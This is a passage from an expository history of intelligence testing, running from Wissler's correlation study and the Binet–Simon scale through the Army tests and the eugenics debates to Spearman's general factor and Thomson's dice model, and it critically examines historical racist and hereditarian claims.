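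Each student spent about 45 minutes in the laboratory. In one test he crossed out every A on a sheet of 500 capital letters, 100 of which were As. In another he named the colours of 100 small squares. For reaction time, Wissler used the average of five responses to a sound. The memory tests included series of digits and a passage of 100 words, which the student wrote down as fully as he could. Wissler used the students' college marks as his independent estimate of ability.

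| Measures compared | Students | r |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction time and crossing out As | 252 | −0.05 |
| Reaction time and naming colours | 118 | 0.15 |
| Naming colours and crossing out As | 159 | 0.21 |
| Digits heard and digits seen, in correct position | 144 | 0.39 |
| Average mark and reaction time | 227 | −0.02 |
| Average mark and crossing out As | 242 | −0.09 |
| Average mark and memory for the passage | 86 | 0.19 |
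| Latin and mathematics marks | 228 | 0.58 |
| Latin and Greek marks | 121 | 0.75 |

A student who reacted quickly was no more likely than a slow one to cross out the letters quickly or to get good marks. Even memory for the passage, the mental test that best predicted marks, accounted for less than 4 percent of the variation in them, whereas Latin marks accounted for 56 percent of the variation in Greek marks. Wissler also averaged each student's test results in several ways and found no appreciable correlation between these averages and college standing.

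However, the marks reflected more than ability. The gymnasium grade, which depended mainly on attendance, correlated 0.53 with a student's average, about as strongly as marks in mathematics correlated with marks in rhetoric. Diligence may therefore explain part of the agreement among the marks.

### How much the figures refuted

Psychologists had good reason to take these results as a refutation. Cattell and Galton had expected simple measurements to reveal something general about a person. If quickness were a basic trait that showed in everything a person did, the tests of speed should have correlated with one another, but they barely did. The data also came from Cattell's own laboratory, so nobody could easily blame a hostile or careless tester. Wissler wrote that the results led him to doubt "the existence of such a thing as general ability". He suggested that a person might be the sum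 of very many small abilities, combined more or less by chance. But he did not claim that his coefficients were final, and he thought further testing "more desirable than ever before".

Later critics pointed out that the measurements were unreliable. Random error in either of two measures pulls the correlation between them towards zero, and Charles Spearman soon worked out a correction for this. In Wissler's own data, students' first reaction times correlated only 0.31 with their fifth, and their fourth only 0.55 with their fifth. Many of the other tests were given just once. Students who drew a line to match a 5 cm standard in their first year and again in their last did not keep their rank at all.

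This objection does not apply to every test. Wissler divided 35 students into four groups by how fast they crossed out the letter A in their first year, and 25 of them held the same relative position three or four years later. He reported similar stability for average reaction times. These two measures were evidently steady enough to reveal a strong relation with college marks if one had existed.

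Another objection is that the students had all passed the entrance examination. Wissler regarded this as an advantage because it made the group uniform, but a correlation usually shrinks when the people in the sample are much alike. For the five invented children in the first section, scores at the two sittings of the test correlate 0.8. If a school admitted only the three with the highest scores at the first sitting, Carl, Dora and Emil, the correlation among those three would be 0.5. A test of the whole population might well have produced higher correlations than Columbia's. Selection cannot fully explain the low correlations, though, because the same students' marks correlated strongly with one another.

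Wissler noticed that several researchers had found better results with children. Kirkpatrick, for instance, combined several tests, mostly of speed, and found what seemed to be a moderate correlation with class standing among about 400 elementary school pupils. Wissler took his explanation from the anthropologist Franz Boas, who had suggested that the apparent link between height and mental ability in schoolchildren reflects how mature they are for their age. A child who is ahead in development will do most things better than his classmates, but the advantage disappears once everyone has grown up. On this account, the tests measured maturity, and a child's score had to be compared with what was normal at that age, as Binet and Simon did in their 1905 scale.

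### More complex tasks

Other researchers were meanwhile testing people on tasks that looked more like thinking. The simplest of these is digit span, which Joseph Jacobs introduced in *Experiments on Prehension* (1887). The examiner reads out numerals, letters or nonsense syllables in a monotone, about two a second, and counts how many the person can repeat. Jacobs found that the span increased with age and was longer in pupils who ranked higher in their class, and he proposed it as a test of mental capacity. One of the series used at Columbia was:

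4 8 3 7 1 9 6 2

In the digit-span test, students heard the digits once and wrote them down. About half remembered all the digits, though many of these put some in the wrong order, and the score for correct position correlated only 0.16 with college marks. In schools, according to Wissler, Bolton found that span grew with age but was unrelated to class standing, while Binet and Vaschide found some relation between span and class standing but none between reaction time and class standing. Digit span is a borderline example of a complex task, and Cattell's test with consonants is nearly the same test.

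By then Binet had moved on from his early theory of images to the differences between individuals. In 1896 he and Victor Henri reviewed the existing mental tests, including Cattell's, and judged them all very incomplete, as *The program of individual psychology (1895-1896) by Alfred Binet and Victor Henri* (2014) recounts. They wanted psychologists to examine higher processes such as memory, imagination and comprehension directly, because they believed people differ far more in these than in their sensations. They were proposing a research programme and did not yet have a finished test.

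The German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus came closer to one. Ebbinghaus (1897), in *Über eine neue Methode zur Prüfung geistiger Fähigkeiten*, described a test for schoolchildren in which they filled the gaps in a printed text. He called it the combination method, because the pupil has to combine fragments into something that makes sense. It separated stronger from weaker pupils, which the Columbia tests had failed to do with students. Cattell's department tried a passage of the same type, and one of its phrases reads:

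"transitions which at first sight ______ us by their abruptness"

To fill the gap, a reader has to see that a verb is missing, know what abruptness is, and think of its effect on people. Both "startle" and "surprise" fit, so the examiner must decide which answers to accept, a decision that isn't needed when measuring reaction time. Wissler mentioned the passage only as an experiment and said the department had not yet found a satisfactory method for tests of this kind.

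Ebbinghaus's test may have succeeded because it measured the general ability that Galton had hoped to measure by testing the senses, or just good schooling. The correlation between IQ and school grades has the same two possible explanations.

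## The Binet–Simon scale and mass testing, 1905–1923

Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon wrote their intelligence test for the Paris schools. France had made primary education compulsory in 1882, and by 1904 teachers were complaining publicly about pupils who could not keep up. That October the minister of public instruction appointed a commission, which included Binet, to decide how to educate these children. In *The Development of Intelligence in Children*, the English edition of their papers, Binet and Simon (1916) report that the commission wanted every child examined before being moved to a special class but did not decide what the examiner should ask.

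Doctors already had names for degrees of intellectual disability: idiot, imbecile and *débile*, from most to least severe, all technical terms at the time. But they applied them so inconsistently that one child had four certificates with four different labels: imbecile, idiot, *débile* and degenerate. Parents and hospitals also had reasons to influence the diagnosis. Parents who wanted to keep a child in the ordinary school would praise his understanding, while parents who hoped for free board in an institution might coach him to seem slow. A hospital could make its treatment look effective by choosing a severe label on admission and a milder one on discharge. Binet and Simon wanted a method that would give the same result whoever used it. They also thought the children deserved this, since a place in a special class "can never be a mark of distinction".

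### Thirty tests in order of difficulty

In *New Methods for the Diagnosis of the Intellectual Level of Subnormals*, Binet and Simon (1905) presented the first scale, 30 short tests arranged from easiest to hardest. They had tried many more on children aged two to twelve in schools, hospitals, orphanages and asylums, and kept those that best separated normal children from children whom adults already considered backward. Each test took about two minutes, and an examination lasted at most twenty minutes because children tired.

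| Number | What the child had to do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Follow a lighted match with the eyes |
| 4 | Tell a piece of chocolate from a block of wood |
| 7 | Hand over a cup, a key or a string when the examiner named it |
| 12 | Say which of two boxes was heavier, one of 3 grams or one of 12 |
| 16 | Explain how paper differs from cardboard, or a fly from a butterfly |
| 25 | Supply the missing words in a story about washing day |
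| 27 | Say what one should do before an important decision |
| 28 | Work out the time after exchanging the hands of an imaginary clock |
| 30 | Explain the difference between esteem and affection |

Normal two-year-olds could pass the first six tests. Test 25 came from Ebbinghaus. In test 28 the child had to say what time it would be if a clock's hands were exchanged. At twenty past six, for example, the long hand points to 4 and the short hand a little past 6, so exchanging them gives about half past four. Binet and Simon asked children who got this far why the answer was not quite right. At half past four the short hand should be midway between 4 and 5, but after the exchange it points exactly at 4.

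Binet and Simon put judgment ahead of keen senses and memory. Helen Keller was blind and deaf but very intelligent, which counted against Galton's approach. Binet and Simon were also studying a girl whose memory was much better than their own but whom they classed as an imbecile. So they looked for absurd answers even in memory tests. They considered it a worse mistake to repeat 3, 0, 8 as 2, 3, 4, 5 than to forget a number. The examiner sometimes asked for a button when there was none on the table, to see whether the child would hand over something else.

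Binet and Simon were too optimistic in believing that they had excluded the effects of schooling because the child did not have to read or write anything. The child must know how to tell the time for the clock test and needs a good vocabulary for the last test.

### The 1908 scale and mental age

Binet and Simon (1908), in *Development of Intelligence*, grouped 58 tests by age, from three to thirteen, which they had not done in 1905. They placed each test at the age where most children passed it, in practice looking for a pass rate of about 75 percent.

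| Age | Some of the tests |
|---|---|
| 3 | Point to nose, eyes and mouth; give family name |
| 5 | Copy a square; count four coins |
| 7 | Say what is missing from unfinished drawings; repeat five digits |
| 9 | Give the full date; arrange five weights in order |
| 11 | Find the absurdity in a sentence; define abstract words |
| 13 | Draw how a folded and cut sheet of paper will look when opened |

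In one test on the Binet–Simon scale, the examiner cut a rectangular card in two along the diagonal and asked the child to put it back together. Only a third of four-year-olds could do it, but hardly one in twelve five-year-olds failed, so Binet and Simon assigned the test to age five. They had first tried a ten-piece puzzle but dropped it because success depended on a lucky start and sometimes had nothing to do with age.

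Binet and Simon also used this procedure to decide which answers were more intelligent. When shown a picture of a man and a boy with a loaded cart, a three-year-old lists things in it, such as the man and the cart. A seven-year-old describes what is happening, and a twelve-year-old interprets it, perhaps as people moving out without paying the rent. Binet and Simon admitted that a plain description is less likely to be wrong, but they ranked interpretation higher because only older children attempted it. On their scale, intelligence was whatever improved as children grew up, which is reasonable for comparing children but doubtful for comparing adults.

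René T., a boy of seven whom they examined without any information from his teachers, shows how the scoring worked.

| Tests for age | Passed | What he failed |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 7 of 8 | Did not know the five-franc coin |
| 8 | 3 of 6 | Reading, naming the colour green, dictation |
| 9 | 4 of 6 | The year in the date, remembering a passage |
| 10 | 1 of 5 | Months, coins, making sentences, harder questions |

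A child's basic level was the highest age at which he passed all the tests or all but one, and every five tests he passed above that level added a year. René's basic level was seven. He passed eight tests above it, which added one year and gave him a mental level of eight. He passed one of the tests by saying that a table is made of wood and a horse of meat, which Binet and Simon accepted as better than saying what the things are for. Another boy of about seven, whom they call Mod, passed only the tests up to age five and so was two years behind.

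Binet and Simon then checked the scale on 203 Paris schoolchildren, examining each for at least half an hour. They found 103 at the level of their age, 44 ahead and 56 behind. This showed that the tests were about the right difficulty on average, though the norms were rough because there were only about twenty children at each age.

### Stern's quotient

American translators turned Binet's "mental level" into "mental age". Binet compared it with the child's actual age by subtraction, but a gap of two years means more at four than at twelve. In 1912 the German psychologist William Stern proposed dividing instead, as the encyclopedia entry *Stern, Louis William* explains. Americans later multiplied the result by 100 to avoid decimals:

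IQ = 100 × mental age / actual age

René's IQ is 100 × 8/7, or about 114. Mod's is 100 × 5/7, or about 71. A twelve-year-old with a mental age of ten is two years behind, like Mod, but has an IQ of about 83. If Mod continued to develop at five-sevenths of the usual rate, he would be four years behind at fourteen but would still have an IQ of about 71.

The quotient fails for adults because actual age keeps rising after performance on the tests has stopped improving. A girl of sixteen who performs like the average sixteen-year-old has an IQ of 100. If she gives the same answers at 32, the formula gives her an IQ of 50. A tester can cap the age used as the divisor, as Lewis Terman did at sixteen, but then every adult's IQ depends on the age at which mental growth is assumed to end. Stern acknowledged in *The Theory of the Constancy of Intelligence* that the quotient falls as intellectual development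 approaches its end.

Stern was replying to another German psychologist, W. Peters, who had argued that a constant IQ was an artefact. Testers move tests between age levels until the average child of each age has an IQ of 100, so a constant average shows only that they have done this properly. Stern agreed about averages but said his question was about the same child tested repeatedly. American retests suggested that a child's IQ usually stayed within about five points of its earlier value and had a one in twenty chance of changing by 15 points or more. He thought the ability was therefore probably inborn. But most children also keep the same parents, neighbourhood and school system, so a stable score could also reflect stable surroundings.

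Stern was cautious about using IQ. He thought a low score could show which schools and professions were beyond someone, but that a high one was a poor guide to what a person would create, because interests, will and special talents also matter.

### What Binet thought the scale could show

Binet and Simon limited the 1905 examination to a child's present state. They did not try to say why the child was behind or whether he would improve. They thought the scale could only rank people, not measure them in the strict sense, because one person's intelligence cannot be laid alongside another's as two lengths can. For practical purposes, they treated the ranking as equivalent to a measure.

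In 1908 Binet and Simon warned that their scoring rule was arbitrary and that a different rule could give quite different results. In one example, a nine-year-old named Jean failed two of the tests for age nine and two of those for age ten. The basic rule put his level at eight, but extra credit for tests he passed above that level raised it to nine. Binet and Simon called it absurd to judge a child by any single test, and compared the hasty examiner to someone who expects a station weighing machine to print out the answer.

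Binet and Simon also separated intelligence from success at school, which requires steady effort, attention and a certain docility. A half-hour examination cannot show these qualities well because almost any child pays attention when an adult is sitting beside him. They thought the line between normal and *débile* depended on circumstances. A peasant who managed well in the fields might count as *débile* in the city. A lawyer's son who could only do menial work might also count as *débile*, so two people with the same ability could receive different diagnoses because their fathers had different jobs.

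Binet and Simon wrote that they now had an instrument for measuring children's intellectual development. With it, they found that of 25 children whom doctors had sent to asylums, three had normal intelligence for their age and two were a year ahead. One of the three normal children, a seven-year-old boy, had been certified as an idiot, partly because he could not read.

Binet and Simon's 1908 scale included reading and dictation, which plainly depend on school. They expected later researchers to remove more of the influence of education, and they began the work themselves. In 1911, the year Binet died, they revised the scale and removed both tests, though children still had to know the months and the coins. They also added tests for fifteen-year-olds and adults. The revision appears in English in *A Method of Measuring the Development of the Intelligence of Young Children* (Binet and Simon,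 1913).

### Goddard, Terman and heredity

Henry Goddard ran the research laboratory at the Training School in Vineland, New Jersey, an institution for people with intellectual disabilities. He learned of the tests in Brussels in 1908. When he first read the scale with its age levels, he thought it "too easy, too simple" and put it aside for some weeks. When he tried it on the children at Vineland, he found that it sorted them much as the staff did. By 1916 his laboratory had distributed 22,000 copies of a pamphlet describing the tests and 88,000 record forms. The laboratory also coined the word "moron", from the Greek for foolish, as its translation of *débile*.

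The pamphlet reduced Binet and Simon's ninety-page article to sixteen pages. Goddard later admitted that this had done them an injustice, and many Americans used the tests without reading the authors' discussion of their limits.

Goddard and Terman also interpreted the results very differently from Binet. Minton (1998), in *Commentary on New methods for the diagnosis of the intellectual level*, explains that Binet accepted hereditary upper limits but thought that surroundings could considerably affect intelligence. He devised exercises he called mental orthopedics and hoped that some children would return to ordinary classes. Terman believed that the tests measured innate ability. If he was right, a child's score at age seven could predict a good deal about the adult, and special teaching could do little to change it.

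In 1916 Terman published the Stanford revision of the scale, or Stanford–Binet. It was better constructed than Binet's last version, with 90 tests instead of 54, norms from about a thousand California schoolchildren, and Stern's quotient, multiplied by 100. In the introductory chapter, *The Uses of Intelligence Tests*, Terman (1916) proposed testing every child who was failing at school, to find out whether the cause was poor native ability or something removable, such as bad teaching. But a low score cannot separate these causes, because bad teaching may lower the score too. Terman also wanted to find gifted children whom poverty held back.

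Terman predicted that tests would bring tens of thousands of "high-grade defectives" under society's control, and that this would curtail their reproduction and reduce crime and poverty. His evidence came mostly from prisons and reform schools. The share of inmates whom testers classed as feeble-minded ranged from about 16 percent in a women's institution in New York to at least 95 percent in a Massachusetts reformatory. Such a wide range suggests that testers were using different standards, though Terman took the figures as agreement. A Chicago study of 564 prostitutes included no mental tests, but Terman was still reasonably certain that half or more of the women were feeble-minded.

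He also relied on Goddard's history of the Kallikaks, a pseudonym for a family with two branches descended from the same Revolutionary War soldier. One branch began with a supposedly feeble-minded girl he met at a tavern, the other with his respectable wife. Goddard's researchers counted 143 feeble-minded people among 480 descendants in the first branch and none among 496 in the second. But many of these people had died before Binet's scale existed, so the researchers judged them by reputation. The branches also differed in money, education and social standing, so the comparison could not isolate the effect of heredity.

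Terman wrote that low scores like those of two boys of Portuguese descent were very common among Mexican, Native American and Black families. Before he had the data, he predicted that experiments would reveal large racial differences in intelligence that no education could remove.

### The Army tests

After the United States entered the First World War in April 1917, Robert Yerkes, president of the American Psychological Association, gathered Goddard, Terman and other testers at Vineland to write tests for recruits. The Binet scale had to be given to one person at a time, which was impossible for an army. Terman brought a written group test by his student Arthur Otis, and the committee built on it. According to Minton, the Army tested about 1.75 million men and used the results to recommend job placements or immediate discharge.

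Men who could read English took Army Alpha, which had eight parts and lasted less than an hour. They followed spoken directions, solved arithmetic problems, chose the most sensible reason for something, decided whether two words meant the same or the opposite, and put scrambled sentences in order. The other parts tested number series, analogies and general information. Army Beta, for men who could not read or did not know English, used mazes, drawings of stacked cubes, patterns of Xs and Os, and a code linking digits with symbols. Men also compared pairs of numbers, drew the missing parts of pictures, and fitted shapes into a square. The examiners gave most of the instructions by gesture and demonstration.

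Some Alpha questions tested only knowledge of life in the United States. One asked whether Crisco was a medicine, a disinfectant, a toothpaste or a food, and another asked what had made the baseball player Christy Mathewson famous. Beta didn't require English, but many of its questions still depended on familiarity with American life. A man had to notice that a tennis court had no net or that a phonograph had no horn, and some recruits had never seen either object. Others had hardly ever held a pencil.

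The biologist Stephen Jay Gould, in *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981), used the Army's own report to describe the testing conditions. Rooms were crowded, time limits were strict, and men at the back sometimes could not hear or see the examiner. Camps differed in how much schooling a man needed to be given Alpha rather than Beta. Men who failed Alpha were supposed to take Beta, and those who failed Beta were supposed to have an individual examination, but camps often lacked the time. On several parts many men scored zero, which suggests that they had not understood what to do and that their scores were poor evidence of their ability.

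The psychologists converted the scores into mental ages. White recruits averaged about thirteen, while Black recruits and recent immigrants from southern and eastern Europe averaged less. Goddard had defined a moron as an adult with a mental age of eight to twelve, and that definition would have covered nearly half of the white recruits. Since most of these men had been supporting themselves, the standard was probably flawed.

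Alpha scores also correlated about 0.75 with years of schooling. The testers thought this was because intelligent people stay at school longer. Critics replied that school teaches people to answer such questions. Both explanations are probably true to some extent, and the Army figures could not separate them. Critics also pointed out that Black recruits from several northern states scored higher than white recruits from several southern ones. This is consistent with schools being better in the North, though those who favored a hereditary explanation answered that the most able Black families had moved there.

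Schools took up group testing quickly. Terman, Yerkes and others adapted the Army tests for grades three to eight with money from the Rockefeller Foundation, and had them ready in 1920. Many schools used such tests in the 1920s and 1930s to divide pupils into classes by ability, as Terman had recommended.

### Brigham, immigration and sterilisation

Carl Brigham, a Princeton psychologist who had worked on the Army tests, reanalysed the results in *A Study of American Intelligence* (1923). He found that immigrants who had lived in the United States for more than twenty years scored about as well as men born there, and that scores fell steadily among more recent arrivals. The obvious explanation is that earlier immigrants had had more time to learn English and become familiar with American life. Brigham instead divided Europeans into Nordic, Alpine and Mediterranean races, following the writer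 Madison Grant, and argued that each wave of immigrants contained fewer Nordics and was less intelligent than the last.

Brigham considered whether language could explain the differences in scores. He found that Nordics from English-speaking countries did better than other Nordics, and that even the latter scored above the Alpine and Mediterranean groups. This comparison is not enough to support his conclusion, because the groups still differed in schooling and in how long they had been in America. He had also estimated the racial make-up of each country without examining the ancestry of the men who took the tests.

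A year later Congress passed the Immigration Act of 1924. It capped immigration from each European country at 2 percent of the number of people born there who were living in the United States in 1890, before most immigrants from southern and eastern Europe had arrived. Historians disagree about how much the tests influenced the law. The psychologist Leon Kamin and later Gould argued that the Army results played a large role, and Gould wrote that members of Congress had invoked them continually. Mark Snyderman and Richard Herrnstein reviewed the hearings and debates for a 1983 article and found very few references to intelligence tests. The historian Franz Samelson also doubted that psychologists had much effect on the law.

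The sceptics have the better case on the narrow question. Congress had already imposed national quotas in 1921, two years before Brigham's book, and fear of competition for jobs, hostility to foreigners and older racial theories were common independently of psychologists' work. Harry Laughlin, the eugenicist who advised the House committee, relied largely on counts of foreign-born people in prisons and asylums. But the printed record cannot show everything legislators had read or believed, and the tests did give scientific prestige to views many of them already held.

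Testing was more directly connected with sterilisation in individual cases, where it gave officials a score to put in the file. Indiana passed the first American sterilisation law in 1907, before Goddard had heard of Binet's scale, so testing did not create the policy. In 1927 the Supreme Court allowed Virginia to sterilise Carrie Buck, a young woman in a state institution, and the evidence against her included a mental age of nine on the Stanford–Binet. The legal historian Paul Lombardo later showed that her school record had been satisfactory and that her own lawyer had barely defended her. American states sterilised more than 60,000 people under such laws during the twentieth century.

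Brigham withdrew his conclusions in 1930, in "Intelligence Tests of Immigrant Groups". He now held that the parts of the Army tests measured different things, so testers could not validly add up the scores. He also held that existing tests could not compare national or racial groups. Tests in English were especially unsuitable for people who had grown up speaking another language at home. He called his own study one of the most pretentious of its kind and "without foundation". Minton notes that by then the other testers most closely associated with the Army's racial comparisons had also recanted. The retraction came too late to affect the 1924 law, which remained the basis of American immigration policy until 1965.

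### Lippmann against Terman

Walter Lippmann had attacked the testers' claims in six *New Republic* articles in the autumn of 1922, before Brigham's book appeared. Terman replied that December, and Lippmann answered him in January 1923.

Lippmann began with the claim, spread by the popular writer Lothrop Stoddard, that the average American adult had a mental age of about fourteen. He thought this was as silly as saying that the average mile is three-quarters of a mile long. The claim is not quite so absurd, because mental age refers to children's performance, and the average adult might do no better on a test than the average fourteen-year-old. But the figure caused alarm because it was lower than Terman's adult standard of sixteen, which he had based on a small and odd group of people, including businessmen, high-school students, unemployed men and young delinquents. The Army had tested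 far more adults, so Lippmann was right that the reasonable response was to correct the standard.

His argument about time limits was weaker. He said the Army could have produced more or fewer men with an A simply by changing the time allowed. That is true, and the Army had chosen the number of As with its need for officers in mind. But the time allowed had much less effect on the ranking. When the Army's psychologists had doubled it, scores rose but the men stayed in almost the same order.

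Lippmann made a more serious objection, that testers could not define intelligence. They guessed which puzzles might require it, then checked the guesses against success at school and teachers' opinions of their pupils. If they kept the puzzles that agreed with the teachers, later agreement would not show that the test measured intelligence, because testers would only be restating the teachers' ranking in numbers and calling it intelligence. Boring's definition of intelligence as what the tests test, published a few months later, does not answer this objection.

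The charge is partly true. Goddard had trusted the scale because its results matched his staff's judgments, and Binet and Simon had cited as confirmation that the pupils teachers called brightest did brilliantly on it. But Binet and Simon also chose their tests by age, without asking teachers, and they found normal intelligence in children whom doctors called feeble-minded. A scale that only copied the doctors' opinions could not have produced that result.

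Testers could also reply that a score predicts things nobody knew when the child took the test, such as marks from a different teacher several years later. In 1916 Terman described a boy of seven and a half who scored above the twelve-year level, although his teacher and parents had noticed nothing remarkable about him. Such cases could show that a test adds information only if someone follows the children afterwards. Otherwise the tester can count agreement with teachers as proof that the test works and disagreement as the teacher's mistake. Where later studies did follow children, the scores predicted school marks moderately well. This answers the claim that the tests merely repeated what teachers already thought, but not Lippmann's wider point, because later marks also come from teachers and a test that predicts them may be measuring fitness for school. Lippmann accepted that tests might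 help schools to place pupils.

Lippmann saw no evidence that the tests measured heredity. Terman had found that the link between a child's IQ and the family's social position became weaker as children grew older. He argued that if the home affected IQ, its effect should build up over the years. Lippmann replied that the home matters most before a child starts school, and that school then makes children's experiences more alike. The same figures fit both accounts. Terman's answer was mostly ridicule. He compared Lippmann to people who denied evolution or believed that the earth was flat, and suggested research into the effects of different pacifiers and nursery rhymes on IQ. He also appealed to psychologists' agreement that people differ in tested ability, but that agreement did not establish why they differ.

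Finally, Lippmann objected to the power testers would have if people believed them. A school that treated a score as a child's inborn limit might stop trying to teach him more. He wrote that he hated "the impudence of a claim that in fifty minutes you can judge" a person's fitness for life. Terman regarded this as an emotional reaction to unwelcome facts. But Terman's plans to place "high-grade defectives" under state guardianship gave Lippmann good reason to worry.

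The dispute over heredity continued long after the articles. In the 1930s researchers at the University of Iowa reported marked rises in IQ among children who had gone to preschool or into adoptive homes. Their director, George Stoddard, had met Simon in Paris and saw himself as continuing Binet's work. Terman and his allies replied in 1940 that the studies' methods were seriously flawed, and neither side persuaded the other. Terman did become less certain about race. The National Academy of Sciences' memoir of him (2024) describes notes he made in his copy of his autobiography, beside a sentence about Black and white Americans. In 1951 he wrote that he was less sure of it, and in 1955 that he was less sure still.

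## Spearman's general factor and its rivals

Carl Brigham came to reject adding up the scores on different parts of the Army tests. Most testers did add such scores, and Charles Spearman gave them their best justification. Spearman (1904), in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, argued that results on quite different tasks correlate because the tasks all depend on one common function. He later called this function g. Psychologists, who also call it the general factor, still disagree about whether it is an ability people have or only a convenient summary of their scores.

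### The children of two schools

Spearman wanted to know whether Galton had been right to connect keen senses with ability. Binet and Ebbinghaus had turned to complex tasks, but Spearman chose the simplest act that still seemed intellectual to him, telling two sensations apart. He tested 123 people, and his most careful work was at two schools.

Spearman tested the 24 oldest children at a village school in Berkshire, a hundred yards from his house. Each came to the house on three different days, for tests of hearing, sight and weight. Spearman plucked a one-stringed instrument twice and asked which note was higher. In the other tests the child picked the darker of two cards or the heavier of two weights that looked the same. He reduced the difference until the child could give just eight right answers out of ten. He also tested 33 boys together on pitch at a preparatory school that trained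 boys mainly for Harrow, with several masters in the room to keep order.

Spearman used several measures of intelligence without first deciding what it was. At the preparatory school he used examination results in four subjects, adjusted for the boys' ages. In the village he obtained a ranking of the children by brightness at school work, and asked the oldest child to rank the others by "sharpness and common sense out of school". The second-oldest child gave another ranking, coming in as the oldest left so that the two could not compare notes.

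The three senses and three rankings in the village gave nine correlations. All were positive, with an average of 0.38. At the preparatory school, pitch discrimination correlated 0.51 on average with the four subjects. These figures were much higher than Wissler's at Columbia, but Spearman thought that measurement error had still made them too low. He corrected for this by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities:

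corrected r = observed r / √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

Spearman took the reliability of the examinations to be 0.86, the correlation between papers in the same subject. He had given the pitch test only once and had no reliability for it, so he used 0.64, the agreement between the two village children's rankings of common sense. The corrected correlation was therefore 0.51 / √(0.86 × 0.64) = 0.69. But the agreement between those rankings is poor evidence of the reliability of a hearing test given at another school.

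The formula is sound when the errors are random. Spearman checked it by having a man and a woman shoot at the same series of numbered bands on a target. With perfect aim, the numbers they hit would have correlated 1.00, but they correlated only 0.52. The man's rounds correlated 0.74 with one another and the woman's 0.36, so the corrected correlation was 0.52 / √(0.74 × 0.36), or about 1.00.

He then applied the same reasoning to the village children. The rankings of intelligence correlated 0.55 with one another, the tests of the three senses correlated 0.25 with one another, and the average correlation between the two sets was 0.38. Dividing 0.38 by √(0.55 × 0.25) gives 1.02, or 1.01 in Spearman's own calculation. A true correlation cannot be higher than 1, so some of the figures must have been inaccurate. Spearman averaged the result with two other estimates and got 1.00. He concluded that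 whatever the measures of intelligence have in common is also what the senses have in common, though 24 children were far too few to support such an exact conclusion.

### One factor and four tests

The preparatory school also supplied a table of correlations, which had more influence than the result about the senses.

| | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch | Music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
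| Classics | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| French | | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| English | | | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Mathematics | | | | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Pitch | | | | | 0.40 |

Every correlation is positive. Psychologists have since found this pattern, called the positive manifold, in nearly every collection of ability tests. The correlations also get smaller towards the right and the bottom, with one exception, which Spearman called a hierarchy. He inferred that each activity depends to a different degree on "some common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)", and that dissimilar activities have nothing else in common. He estimated that, after correction for error, this function correlated 0.99 with classics, 0.86 with mathematics and 0.70 with music. Marks at Columbia fitted the hierarchy less well, which he attributed to university students concentrating on the subjects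 they need.

Four invented tests show why a single factor would produce such a hierarchy. Suppose that a person's standardised score on each test is the sum of two parts. One part is g multiplied by a number called the loading, and the other is specific to the test and unrelated to anything else. Let the loadings be 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. Since the tests share only g, the correlation between any two is the product of their loadings:

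r12 = 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72

r13 = 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63

r14 = 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54

r23 = 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56

r24 = 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48

r34 = 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42

The six correlations can be paired off in three ways so that each pair covers all four tests. Multiplying the correlations in each pair gives the same number every time, because each product contains all four loadings once:

r12 × r34 = 0.72 × 0.42 = 0.3024

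r13 × r24 = 0.63 × 0.48 = 0.3024

r14 × r23 = 0.54 × 0.56 = 0.3024

A researcher starts with the correlations and works back to the loadings. For test 1, r12 × r13 / r23 = 0.72 × 0.63 / 0.56 = 0.81, and the loading is the square root of 0.81, or 0.9. Factor analysis is a family of methods for doing this with many tests and, if necessary, several factors. The square of a loading is the share of a test's variation that the factor accounts for. In this example g accounts for 81, 64, 49 and 36 percent of the variation in the four tests, or 57.5 percent on average.

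Spearman later made the equality of such products his main test for a general factor. In his 1904 table, the three products for classics, French, English and mathematics are 0.53, 0.52 and 0.47. With so few boys, the differences could easily be due to chance.

### Thomson's dice

The British educational psychologist Godfrey Thomson accepted Spearman's arithmetic but showed that it did not establish a general factor. In *A Hierarchy Without a General Factor*, Thomson (1916) used dice to simulate mental tests. Each die stood for one influence on performance, and the score on a "test" was the total of its dice. Tests that share dice will correlate. One test had 20 dice and another had 21, and they shared five, so the expected correlation was 5 / √(20 × 21), or 0.24.

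Thomson made up ten tests from 145 dice. Of these, 109 each counted toward only one test, and the other 36 each counted toward two to five. No die counted toward more than half the tests, so there was nothing like a general factor. He and his students threw the whole set 36 times, once for each boy in an imaginary class. The criterion Spearman used at the time was supposed to be near 1 if there was a general factor, and for the dice it averaged 1.04. Thomson calculated that researchers would need more than 1,000 test-takers to begin to tell his arrangement from a real general factor.

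Thomson had chosen by hand which tests shared which dice, and Spearman objected to this. In later versions Thomson left the choice to chance. Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, sets out the mathematics of this sampling theory, though he is on Spearman's side. Imagine that the mind has 1,000 small processes, which Thomson called bonds, all independent and equally important. Test 1 uses a random 81 percent of them and test 2 a random 64 percent. On average they share 0.81 × 0.64 × 1,000, or about 518, so the expected correlation is:

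r12 = 518.4 / √(810 × 640) = 518.4 / 720 = 0.72

If tests 3 and 4 use 49 and 36 percent of the processes, the other five correlations also match those in the previous example. The expected correlation between two tests equals the square root of the product of their shares, and the square roots of 0.81, 0.64, 0.49 and 0.36 are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. Factor analysis would therefore find the same loadings whether a single ability affects all four tests or the tests draw on a thousand unrelated processes. In the second case, a person does well on all four tests by having many processes that work well.

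Correlations can therefore show that tests overlap but not what they share. A general factor may cause the correlations, or it may be a by-product of whatever does. Thomson warned against concluding that general ability was a fiction, since his argument left open whether it existed. *Measuring mental capacity*, a much later comparison of the two models, also found them statistically indistinguishable, although they imply very different things about how the brain works.

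Shalizi (2007), in *g, a Statistical Myth*, repeated Thomson's experiment on a computer. He simulated 1,000 people taking 11 tests that drew on 2,766 independent abilities, and one factor accounted for 48 percent of the variation in scores. The average over a thousand repetitions was 29 percent. He also pointed out that if all the correlations in a table are positive, factor analysis must find a general factor with positive loadings. Finding such a factor therefore adds no evidence beyond the positive correlations themselves.

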